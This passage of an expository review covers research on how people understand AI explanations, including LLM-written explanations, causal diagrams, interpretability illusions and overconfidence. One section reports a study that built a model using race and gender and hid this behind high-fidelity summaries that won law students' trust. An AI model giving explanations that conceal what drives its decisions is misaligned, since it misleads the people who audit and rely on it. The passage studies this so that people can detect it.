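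*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a prediction alone with three kinds of explanation. People followed the model more often when they had an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, so their decisions were about as accurate as with the prediction alone. The analysis that separated right from wrong predictions was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

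*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier work consistent with these findings, in which people tended to believe plausible long explanations without examining their logic. The findings are also unsurprising because checking a paragraph of reasoning can take as long as answering the question, while accepting it takes no effort.

The reader's prior knowledge also seems to matter. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared answers shown alone with answers shown alongside either a summary of the model's reasoning or the full reasoning. People who said they knew the solution to a problem immediately were most accurate when they saw only the answer. They could check it themselves, so an explanation added little and could mislead them. People who said they could not solve the problem did much better with either the summary or the full reasoning than with the answer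 alone.

An explanation can also improve decisions without making people better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave advice based on several kinds of data. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice based on each kind of data, an explanation, or both. People correctly followed or correctly rejected the advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9% when they saw both additions.

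The people who saw the most parts did best, but the groups differed in how often they followed the advice, not in how well they told good advice from bad. Across all groups, people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. If the groups were of equal size, these figures imply that the advice was right about 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always following it. Anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their scores. If the advice had usually been wrong, the same explanations could have lowered their scores.

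## When does a simple explanation help more than none, and when does it do harm?

A short explanation can be better than a long one and still be worse than none. People usually already know something about a topic, so a fair test of an explanation needs a comparison group that doesn't receive it. Experiments with such a group have found that small causal diagrams improve decisions when they show only what the decision requires. Other fairly simple diagrams, about topics people already knew well, made decisions worse.

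### Diagrams of familiar topics

A causal diagram uses arrows to connect causes to their effects. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested whether such diagrams help with everyday choices in *How causal information affects decisions*. In their first experiment, 1,718 people in the United States advised Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid gaining weight. They could tell her to walk for 30 minutes every weekend, maintain a healthy diet, avoid hanging out with friends or watch less TV. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of her weight.

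Of the people who saw only the question, 88.8% chose the diet, compared with 82.7% of those who also read a short text about the causes of weight and 80.1% of those who saw the same information as a diagram. The diagram seems to have drawn people towards the other causes it contained. It raised the share who recommended the weekend walk from 9.1% to 14.5%, and the share who told Jane to avoid her friends from 0.9% to 4.4%. The diagram included exercise, though in larger amounts than a weekly walk, and an indirect route from social life to weight.

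The second experiment was about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and is meeting friends at a burger restaurant. The best option was to order a chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, which covers both diet and exercise. A diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6% among people without diabetes. Among people with type 2 diabetes, it fell from 61.5% to 50%, but these groups had only 13 and 10 members, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

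Zheng and colleagues repeated both questions with new participants, also asking how confident they were, and got similar results. With a diagram, the share who felt very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% for the question about weight, but rose from 41.7% to 68.8% for the question about Bob among people without diabetes.

A fourth experiment added a question about James, who is close to retirement and wants to reduce the risk in his savings. Causal information lowered the share of correct answers from 70.3% to 58%, whether or not people had experience managing a retirement plan. On a new question about preventing diabetes, people with diabetes answered correctly 41.7% of the time with causal information and 100% of the time without it, but only 19 of them took part. People without diabetes did about equally well either way.

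The evidence is stronger for familiar topics than for personal experience, because causal information did harm in two large samples on weight and one on retirement, while the results for people with diabetes come from a few dozen participants. Participants could read the diagrams well. When a question was about switches on an imaginary conveyor belt, 92% of those with a diagram answered correctly.

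High starting accuracy may explain some of the harm, but it can't explain all of it. Nearly nine in ten people already knew the answer about weight, which left little room for improvement. But people started from about 70% on both the retirement question, where information did harm, and the question about Bob, where it helped.

Zheng and colleagues think people have trouble combining a diagram with what they already believe. In later interviews and surveys, people at least tried to do this. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) report that participants relied on their own knowledge to interpret the information they saw. One called a diagram about weight accurate but "a little oversimplified", and believed that diet mattered more than exercise. In *Tell me something I don't know*, Kleinberg and Marsh tried helping people judge how much they knew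 about a topic before making a decision. Causal information then no longer did harm, but people still did no better with it than when they relied on what they knew.

### Diagrams cut to one decision

Zheng and colleagues' diagrams included causes irrelevant to the correct answer. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) left such causes out in *Less is more*. They started with a complex diagram of the causes of body weight, itself simplified from a British government map with over 100 factors. For each question, they extracted only the path to the answer they considered correct. For the three main questions, these extracts had two to four factors.

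People who saw the small diagrams chose the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 68% both for people who saw the complex diagram and for people who saw none. People with small diagrams also did better than people with complex ones (81% against 63%) on questions about an alien dance contest, a topic nobody had prior knowledge of.

The second experiment covered 12 everyday topics, such as saving for retirement, choosing a college and getting people to vote. The complex diagrams now had 12 factors connected by 12 to 16 arrows. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each experiment.

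| Experiment | No diagram | Cut to the decision | Cut, plus two factors | Complex, path highlighted | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weight | 68 | 84 | – | – | 68 |
| 2: twelve topics | 59 | 73 | – | – | 60 |
| 3a: weight | 65 | – | – | 76 | 62 |
| 3b: twelve topics | 66 | – | – | 81 | 65 |
| 4: twelve topics | 54 | 75 | 63 | – | 59 |
| 5: twelve topics, people choose | 65 | 80 | 77 | – | 70 |

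Comparing figures within a row is safest, because people without a diagram got anywhere from 54% to 66% of the questions right, even though the twelve questions were the same each time.

People with a complex diagram did not do significantly worse than people with no diagram in any of these experiments. So Kleinberg and Marsh did not reproduce the harm that Zheng and colleagues had found, but the complex diagrams in their experiments did not help on average either.

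### Highlighting and small additions

In the third experiment, Kleinberg and Marsh kept the complex diagrams whole and coloured the relevant path orange. For the twelve topics, this raised accuracy from 65% to 81%. For weight, accuracy rose from 62% to 76%, although the advantage over having no diagram was not quite significant. People could therefore use a diagram with twelve factors when shown where to look, which suggests that their main difficulty was finding the relevant part. If they had mainly struggled to reconcile so much information with their beliefs, highlighting should have made little difference, because the information was the same.

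Highlighting was less effective on the alien questions. People got 62% right with it and 56% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The fourth experiment added two factors and two arrows to each small diagram. These should have made the questions easier, because they helped rule out a wrong answer. For example, one question asked how Erica could raise money online for her cat's dental surgery. The larger version of its diagram showed that public recognition encourages people to give, which counts against the option of keeping all donations anonymous. Yet accuracy across the twelve topics fell from 75% to 63%, which was not significantly better than with the complex diagram or with none.

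Kleinberg and Marsh may go too far in concluding that any information a person doesn't need for the decision can distract them. People with the two extra factors still scored 9 points above those with no diagram, and the experiment may have been too small to confirm a difference of that size.

The fifth experiment gives another reason for doubt. Before each question, 800 people chose how much information they wanted. They chose "just the basics" for 42% of questions, the basics plus a little extra for 23%, nothing for 21% and everything for 14%. They were right 80% of the time with the basics and 77% with a little extra, which is not a significant difference. They did worse with nothing (65%) or everything (70%).

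These comparisons are weaker than those in the other four experiments, because people who choose a small diagram may differ in other ways from people who refuse one. For example, confidence was highest on average when people had asked for no diagram, and more confident participants were slightly less accurate overall. However, participants rated their confidence only after answering all the questions, so the difficulty of the questions may have affected the ratings.

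Unexpectedly, people with graduate degrees were right 65% of the time when they chose the small diagrams, compared with 78% to 79% for everyone else. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that highly educated people may trust a simple diagram less because they suspect it leaves out something important, but did not test this.

### When a chain has only three links to show

One question about weight had no single correct answer. It described Daniel, who is overweight and likes watching TV and cooking from new recipes on weekends. The small diagram for this question showed that seeing food advertisements affects diet, which affects weight. People could advise Daniel to add vegetables to his recipes, which acts on diet, the direct cause of his weight, or to fast-forward through the commercials, which acts on a more distant cause.

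| What people saw | Chose the vegetables | Chose the commercials |
|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 96% | 1% |
| Complex diagram | 85% | 12% |
| Small diagram | 55% | 44% |

The small diagram led about four in ten people to choose the distant cause instead of the direct one. Highlighting the same chain within the complex diagram had a similar but smaller effect. Of those who saw the highlighted chain, 64% chose the vegetables, compared with 93% of those who saw no diagram.

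Whether this is a mistake depends on the rest of the system. If each step in a chain sometimes fails and there is no other route, it is better to act on the last step. Zheng and colleagues used such a chain in a question about aliens who pass thoughts to one another with a 90% chance of success. Putting a thought into the mind of the alien next to the target works 90% of the time, while starting one alien earlier works only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Even so, 23% of people with a diagram and 17% of people who read the same information as text started with the earlier alien.

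In a larger system, though, a distant cause may affect the outcome by several routes and have more influence overall, so Kleinberg and Marsh didn't count either piece of advice to Daniel as wrong. They point to earlier findings that people like to intervene at the start of a causal chain. The advertisements are the start in the small diagram, but several other factors could also be seen as the start in the complex one.

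### Few factors or relevant factors?

Kleinberg and Marsh knew the answer before they drew the small diagrams, which is the main weakness of these experiments. They kept only the causes that led to it, so the diagrams had few factors and exactly the right ones. This also gave participants a hint, because someone who sees a diagram with three factors can look for the option that mentions them and may get the question right without learning much about the topic. Highlighting the correct path gives the same hint.

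The later experiments partly separate the number of factors in a diagram from their relevance. The highlighted diagrams helped even though they had many factors, with the relevant ones marked. The diagrams with two additions lost much of their benefit; they still had few factors, but some were unnecessary. Both results suggest that relevance matters more than number.

However, no participant saw a small diagram of the wrong factors, which would have shown whether brevity helps by itself. Participants also never had to make a decision that depended on eight or ten causes at once. A large diagram for such a decision would contain only relevant factors, so any remaining difficulty would more likely come from its size, as we would expect from working-memory limits.

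The distinction matters in practice because people who explain a model often don't know what the reader has to decide. Suppose the estate agent tells a client that prices are "mostly size and bathrooms". The summary may match the agent's formula closely on average. But if the client is choosing between a flat on the second floor and one on the sixth, the summary leaves out the weight for floor, the only one she needs. The usual methods for shortening a model don't solve this problem, because they are based on a summary's size and fidelity, not on the reader's question.

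Someone who knows both the decision a person faces and the best answer could simply recommend it. Small diagrams would be most useful when the decision is known but the best answer is not, for instance when a doctor knows which choice a patient faces but the right option depends on what the patient wants. Kleinberg and Marsh did not test such cases. All their questions were about hypothetical decisions for other people, and they acknowledge that people might use a diagram differently when choosing for themselves. They also did not preregister the studies.

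### The cognitive window

An explanation can also be meant to teach a skill that people will use later, when they can no longer see it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of such an explanation as:

explanatory effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

An explanation helps if people solve more new problems correctly after practising with it than after practising without it, and does harm if they solve fewer. If people get 70% of new problems right after practising without an explanation and 60% after practising with one, the explanation lowered their accuracy by 10 percentage points, even if everyone found it clear.

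Ai and colleagues studied strategies for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A program learned the strategies as logical rules, and the researchers translated them into words and pictures. The rules use the idea of a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In plain words, they are:

- **To win in one move:** complete a line.
- **To win in two moves:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
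- **To win in three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Your opponent has to block it, and you can then use the rule for winning in two.

Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two limits, one on learning the rule and one on using it.

The first limit assumes that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules. A rule consists of clauses, each of which states one step or condition. If there are *m* templates for a clause, *p* basic concepts to put in it and at most *j* conditions per clause, the number of possible rules with *n* clauses is:

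*m*ⁿ × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

Here there are four templates, two concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 possible rules, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues predicted that a rule would do harm if the number of possible rules was too large for the learners. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates this limit as a search too large for working memory, and extends the theory to the order of teaching.

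The second limit concerns whether using the rule takes less work than solving the problem without it. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by counting the symbols a person has to process at each step. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board as a whole, and working out a single legal move requires processing 34. Without the rule, a player who knows only which moves are legal and what counts as a win has to think through the opponent's possible replies. Counting pairs avoids much of this work. Ai and colleagues predict that a rule will have no benefit if it doesn't reduce the work.

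A rule that takes a lot of effort to use could also do harm. They allow for this in their second condition, where they say only that the effect will be zero or negative. A person who follows a long procedure has more chances to lose their place or forget an intermediate result. If they gave up a simpler method of their own to follow it, they may make more mistakes than before.

### Testing the window with a game

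The first trials used ordinary noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the explanations seem to have overwhelmed a group of middle-school pupils. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised the game as Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and winning combinations match those of noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

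The main analysis covered 58 online participants whose initial scores were not unusually high or low. All chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine others while learning which moves were right, and then chose moves in 15 more. During practice, half also saw explanations of why a correct move was right and what was wrong with the alternative.

| Type of position | What the theory predicts | People with explanations, compared with practice alone |
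|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | No benefit, because the rule saves no work | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | A benefit is possible, because the rule is short and saves work | Better (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Harm, because the rule has seven clauses | Worse (*p* = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues think the rule for winning in three moves did harm because people learned only part of it. Someone who remembers "make one pair" but forgets what should follow will make pairs that the opponent blocks, and may do worse than someone who looks ahead without any rule. By their measure, using the rule takes less work than thinking through the opponent's replies, so the effort of using it does not explain the harm.

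Participants' written descriptions of their strategies support this. No participant fully and clearly described how to win in three moves, and those recruited online rarely mentioned more than one of the rule's conditions about pairs. For wins in two moves, a group of students who had seen explanations gave good descriptions in 9 of 23 answers, compared with 1 of 9 answers from students who had not.

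The theory matches the results, but this is a weaker test than it appears. Ai and colleagues estimated how many clauses people could handle (two for the online participants and four for the students) from the descriptions those same people wrote, instead of using a limit from earlier experiments that the new results could have contradicted. Comparing two groups of 29 people could also miss a modest benefit for wins in one move. The student comparison was between seven people and two, which is too few to show anything about accuracy.

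The second limit could still help explain the results with causal diagrams. Most people could already advise Jane about her weight, so a diagram gave them more to read without saving them much thought. People who knew nothing about diabetes had more to gain from a diagram that connected diet and exercise to blood sugar.

### Explanations written by language models

In these game experiments, people had to turn the learned rules into readable explanations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether language models could do this instead. The skill was choosing the best first test to find the one faulty component in an electrical circuit. Each test divides the components into those that might be faulty and those that must be working.

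A good test splits the possibilities evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four provides one bit of information. A test that divides them one and seven provides only about 0.54 bits, because it usually rules out only one. The researchers scored each choice by how much information it gave, from 0 for a test that revealed nothing to 1 for the best test available.

The analysis included 144 participants. Of these, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations by language models, and 42 read concise explanations by experts. Everyone then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching for a number in an ordered list, three problems for which the same strategy works well.

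The experts explained the last step of the strategy in 38 words. They told people to note the sizes of the two groups for each possible test, and to choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The language models' version was more than 300 words long. It included made-up tools such as the "Circuit Divider" and the "Group Size Calculator", with several overlapping reasons for using them.

In the preregistered analysis, neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on any of the three tasks. This included the concise ones.

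The researchers then divided people by how well they did on their first question. Among the 56 who started well, those with expert explanations chose better circuit tests than those who learned alone, by about one standard deviation. They also did better than those with the language models' explanations, who did no better than those who learned alone. Even concise explanations did not help the 88 who started less well.

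This is suggestive at best, since the researchers had not planned the comparison and each group was small. The other benefits of the expert texts appeared only in narrower groups, among strong starters who spent longer reading in the list task and among strong starters who read quickly in the water task, where the benefit was limited to the harder questions. If concise explanations help strong learners, it isn't obvious why slow reading should matter in one task and fast reading in the other.

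Before the trial, three language models rated the system's explanations of the Island Game above the handwritten ones, even though people had learned to win in two moves from the handwritten ones. The system also used two of these models to write explanations. The models marked the handwritten texts down for lacking context and depth. Ai and colleagues conclude that such ratings don't predict what people learn, and they blame the complexity of the longer texts.

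The explanations differed in more than length. To divide the components after a test, the expert text groups those whose current all passes through the test point, while the language models' text groups those that receive all their current from it. Ai and colleagues checked the language models' text and considered it correct, but the two descriptions can give different groups. Suppose components 1 and 2 both feed component 3, which feeds the bulb, and the test point is just after component 1. The expert text correctly puts component 1 in a group by itself, because supplying power there makes up for a fault in component 1 and nothing else. The language models' text would leave that group empty, because component 3 also depends on component 2. Some participants may therefore have gained nothing from the longer explanations, even if they read them carefully, because the instructions were wrong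 for certain circuits.

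## What false conclusions come from what a summary leaves out?

The estate agent may be right that prices are "mostly size and bathrooms", but a client who concludes that the floor makes no difference has inferred something the agent didn't say.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed the terms soundness and completeness from logic to describe how an explanation can fall short. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the model, and completeness is how much of the model the explanation describes. In one version of the agent's formula, a lift adds $5,000 on the first floor and $80,000 on the sixth. It would be unsound to tell a client that a lift adds $40,000 on every floor, and sound but incomplete to tell her only what it adds on the sixth.

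In experiments, people often fill the gaps in an incomplete explanation with something false. The explanation misleads them only if they do this, whereas an unsound explanation misleads anyone who believes it.

### Four explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues varied both properties in a study of 17 people with no background in computer science. Each person listened to up to eight songs that a program had picked for them, and said why they thought it had picked each one. The program found 15 people with similar taste among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and selected artists they played. It then used 100 decision trees, which considered features such as loudness and tempo, to choose songs by those artists.

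Participants read the program's reasons on paper. The soundest version showed some of the program's 100 trees. A less sound version showed a single tree that imitated all 100, and the least sound showed a tree with only one feature, such as how danceable the song was. More complete versions showed more of the similar listeners and the program's confidence in each song, and the most complete also included a flowchart of the whole process.

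The researchers scored understanding from 0 to 10, based on each person's correct statements about the program minus their incorrect ones. The four people whose version was both the soundest and the most complete earned three of the four best scores, while most of the five with a middling version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the first version to overload people and the middling one to work best. People with sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. The least sound version made people trust the program's explanations less, and the three lowest trust ratings all came from people who had it. One of them couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up on the sheet.

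Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but with four or five people per group, the evidence is only suggestive. The scores also partly measure what was on the sheets. Someone who saw one tree and said the program followed one tree lost credit, even though they had repeated the explanation correctly.

Regardless of version, every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. Yet they all had a sheet listing all its inputs, and one had read it several times before asking whether the program considered lyrics. A complete list may not help much if people don't realise it is complete.

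### Treating one case as a rule

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The network used six factors, and an applicant called Alex had a score of 31. Participants saw three explanations of his score, one at a time:

- a list of how much each factor had raised or lowered it
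- the smallest set of changes that would have given Alex a better result
- a curve for each factor, showing how his score would change if that factor varied and the others stayed the same.

People generally understood what each explanation showed. But when a question went beyond what was shown, they rarely noticed, and they based their answer on a guess about how the explanation worked. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because reading them correctly can depend on details they don't show.

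For example, all nine participants assumed that the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. They would be right if the network added up its factors. But if the factors interact, the same change can help one applicant and hurt another. With the lender who approves people who answer yes to exactly one of two questions, changing the first answer from no to yes gets a loan for someone who answered no to the second, and loses it for someone who answered yes. One applicant's curve can't show whether the factors interact.

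### Missing an interaction

People made a related mistake with the list of contributions. Four of the nine thought it showed which way Alex should change each factor. One reasoned that three factors had counted against Alex, so their values must be low and he should increase them. But a factor can also count against an applicant because its value is too high.

Interactions between factors make it even harder to get advice from such a list. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the invented example of a patient who learns that cholesterol contributed most to his predicted risk of a heart attack. He might conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough, but how much that changes the prediction could depend on his blood pressure or how often he exercises. He can't learn this from the list, because models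 that combine their factors differently can produce identical contributions, as two of the lenders did.

### Reading an unlisted factor as irrelevant

Seven of the nine people interviewed thought that the factors in the smallest set of changes were the ones that had mattered most to Alex's score. This doesn't follow, because a search for the smallest change favours factors that move the score when changed only a little. Another factor might have lowered Alex's score more but been left out because he would have to change it a great deal.

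This mistake is more serious when people would object to the missing factor. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use when advising judges on bail. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates. They showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three summaries, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

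| What students saw | Race and gender listed? | Jail terms and missed court dates listed? | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Most students trusted the model if they didn't see race and gender in the explanation, and their written reasons suggest that they mainly looked for those two factors. The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference between them is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

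### Mistaking a correlate for the real factor

The summary that earned the most trust was also flawed because it listed previous jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use. A reader would naturally think these facts led the model to classify someone as risky. The summary reproduced nearly all of the model's decisions only because its facts correlated closely with the ones the model used.

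Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. Suppose two factors always have the same value, and the model uses only the second. A summary that uses only the first will match every output but be wrong about which factor the model uses. This is the reverse of Rudin's worry about ProPublica's formula, which may have included race when COMPAS did not use it.

Someone who wants to hide an objectionable factor may therefore be able to choose a high-fidelity summary that omits it. This works when the remaining factors carry much the same information, as a zip code can about race. Measuring fidelity on ordinary cases won't expose the omission, but an auditor with access to the model could expose it by changing only a person's race in the input and checking whether the output changes.

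Letting people ask their own questions may help too. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore several explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model, but six people are too few to show how well this works in general.

Later work found that people draw false conclusions even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, gave 200 people accurate explanations of simple models and tested whether they could tell what each explanation did and did not show. People best understood lists of important factors and charts of which inputs led to which decision, but they also read too much into these explanations most often. Those who did tended to be overconfident.

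A correlate can also mislead people about the world, even if the explanation is right about the model. If the patient lowers a value that raises his predicted risk, the prediction may fall. His actual risk will fall only if that value is a cause of heart attacks, or if whatever he did to lower it also protects his heart.

### Trusting a summary outside its data

Two factors that are correlated in one set of data may not be correlated in another, so a summary can stop matching its model when the data change. The same problem affects attempts to label the parts of a neural network.

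Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an early language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave each neuron its highest values. If those sentences had something in common, someone might take that to be the neuron's meaning.

In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle and a plan for a football stadium. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who had only the Quora questions could reasonably have labeled this a neuron for song meanings, but that label would have been useless for the novels.

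Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two people independently looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had chosen the sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But the patterns often changed with the source of the text, and the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

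Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how the model arranges sentences. It puts similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences for almost any neuron are likely to include a cluster on one subject. Each collection of sentences also occupies a different region, so it supplies different clusters. The annotators contributed too, since some saw patterns much more readily than others.

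For 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common words the researchers checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose in all four collections, which is far more pairs than chance would produce. The researchers therefore don't dismiss labels altogether, but they recommend testing any label on several datasets. This would also catch the changing concept lists that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for photographs.

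Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested the same concern with simplified versions of whole models. They trained small language models to complete strings of brackets, such as "([])", using 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers simplified the information the model uses for this, keeping as few as four dimensions, and ran the simplified model alongside the original.

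The original model and its simplified version made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time on arrangements of brackets that had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated what the original could do.

A different simplification erred in the other direction. It made the model look back at exactly one earlier symbol instead of spreading its attention over several. It matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better. So a person can't correct for the problem by assuming that a model is always better, or always worse, than its summary.

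Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and then tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger for tasks that require a precise rule, such as matching brackets, than for tasks where many nearby clues help. Summaries may therefore be least reliable when a model has to follow a precise rule in a new situation.

Researchers disagree about some later claims of illusions. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that altering selected directions inside a network to test what they represent can also mislead researchers. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained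 and evaluated the method. This method is different from the one that produced the labels for neuron 221.

### Supplying what is missing

One obvious remedy is to give people a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. In the paper with the heart-attack example, Xuan and colleagues propose choosing such pairs systematically. A designer first lists what an explanation shows and what people are likely to misread into it, and then looks for another that fills the gap. They measure what the second explanation adds like this:

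information gain = information in the second explanation − information the two share

The aim is not to maximize this, because people may struggle to connect two explanations with nothing in common. The formula is also more of a guide than a calculation, since the paper suggests measuring information by things like the number of features and the explanation's length but gives no exact method.

For the heart patient, they would pair the list of contributions with the smallest set of changes that lowers his predicted risk, perhaps a little more exercise and lower blood pressure. The set of changes would correct his idea that he has to start with cholesterol, and the list would keep him from thinking that cholesterol doesn't matter. But the two together would not show him whether exercise and blood pressure interact, because a model that just adds up its factors could also require both changes.

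The 2025 paper left testing these pairs on people to future work. The interviews about Alex were a partial test, and the results were discouraging. Xuan and colleagues showed people the three explanations separately, then all together. The three contained enough information to answer every question about Alex, but people often stuck with the one they liked best and interpreted the others to fit it. One participant had wrongly ranked the factors by looking at the curves, and when the list seemed to match that ranking, took this as proof that the curves showed importance.

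A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct people either. One person still believed that the smallest set of changes contained the important factors, even after the chatbot had shown the list of contributions. The chatbot had answered the question with that list but had not explained why the set of changes could not answer it.

The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, which compares each question with a written description of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If someone looking at the curves asks which factor mattered most, the chatbot explains that a curve shows how the score would respond to a change, not how much the factor contributed. It then shows the list of contributions, which answers the question.

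To test it, they recruited 320 people online and kept the answers of the 316 who passed the attention checks. Each person saw either lists of contributions or curves, and practised on two applicants. One group had only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second could question a chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer when it was correct.

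| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of contributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who used the chatbots seem to have become better at telling which questions the explanation could answer and which it couldn't. If they had only learned to say "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on the four questions that the explanation did answer. Instead, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for people who saw lists and used the Navigator, and by 13.4 percentage points for those who saw curves.

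The Navigator had some advantages in this test. Its descriptions covered mistakes that the researchers had already seen in the interviews, so it might do less well with mistakes that nobody anticipated. People with a chatbot also spent more time on the study, about 16 minutes compared with 10. No group received extra explanations without a statement of the limits, so the only evidence against that simpler remedy comes from nine interviews.

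People who had used the Navigator still failed to recognise more than a third of the questions that their explanation could not answer. They had spent an average of 7.4 minutes using it to learn how to read explanations of a network with only six factors.

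## Do people know when a short explanation has helped them?

People who misread an explanation often feel that they have understood it, so asking users whether a short explanation was clear can give a misleading picture of whether it helped them. Psychologists have found that people are poor judges of their own understanding of how things work, and people who read explanations of machine learning models seem to be no better.

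### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave this kind of overconfidence its name, the illusion of explanatory depth, in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
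3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. This is more specific than general overconfidence, since Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their knowledge of how things work.

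Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes, and two seem especially relevant to short explanations. Complex things have parts within parts, and someone who can name the main parts may think they know how the whole thing works. It is also hard to say what a complete explanation would contain. Someone explaining a zipper has no obvious place to stop, whereas someone asked for the capital of Peru knows whether they have an answer. An estate agent's client who hears that prices are "mostly size and bathrooms" can name the two main parts of the formula. She may feel she knows how the agent sets prices, even though she couldn't say how much either factor adds.

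*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it rather than learn about radio waves.

### Explanations of a loan model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure to a model that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The model combined 100 decision trees but used only seven facts about each borrower. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk for each. Cells were red for facts that raised the risk and blue for facts that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. In one request, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. The table left out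 effects smaller than one point.

Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 took part online without one. Most had little practical knowledge of AI. They could load new requests and invent their own borrowers to see what the model would predict. They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, took an eight-question test, and saw their results beside the model's answers. Before all this, the online group first studied the predictions without any explanation. The table shows how people rated their understanding at each stage, from 1 to 7.

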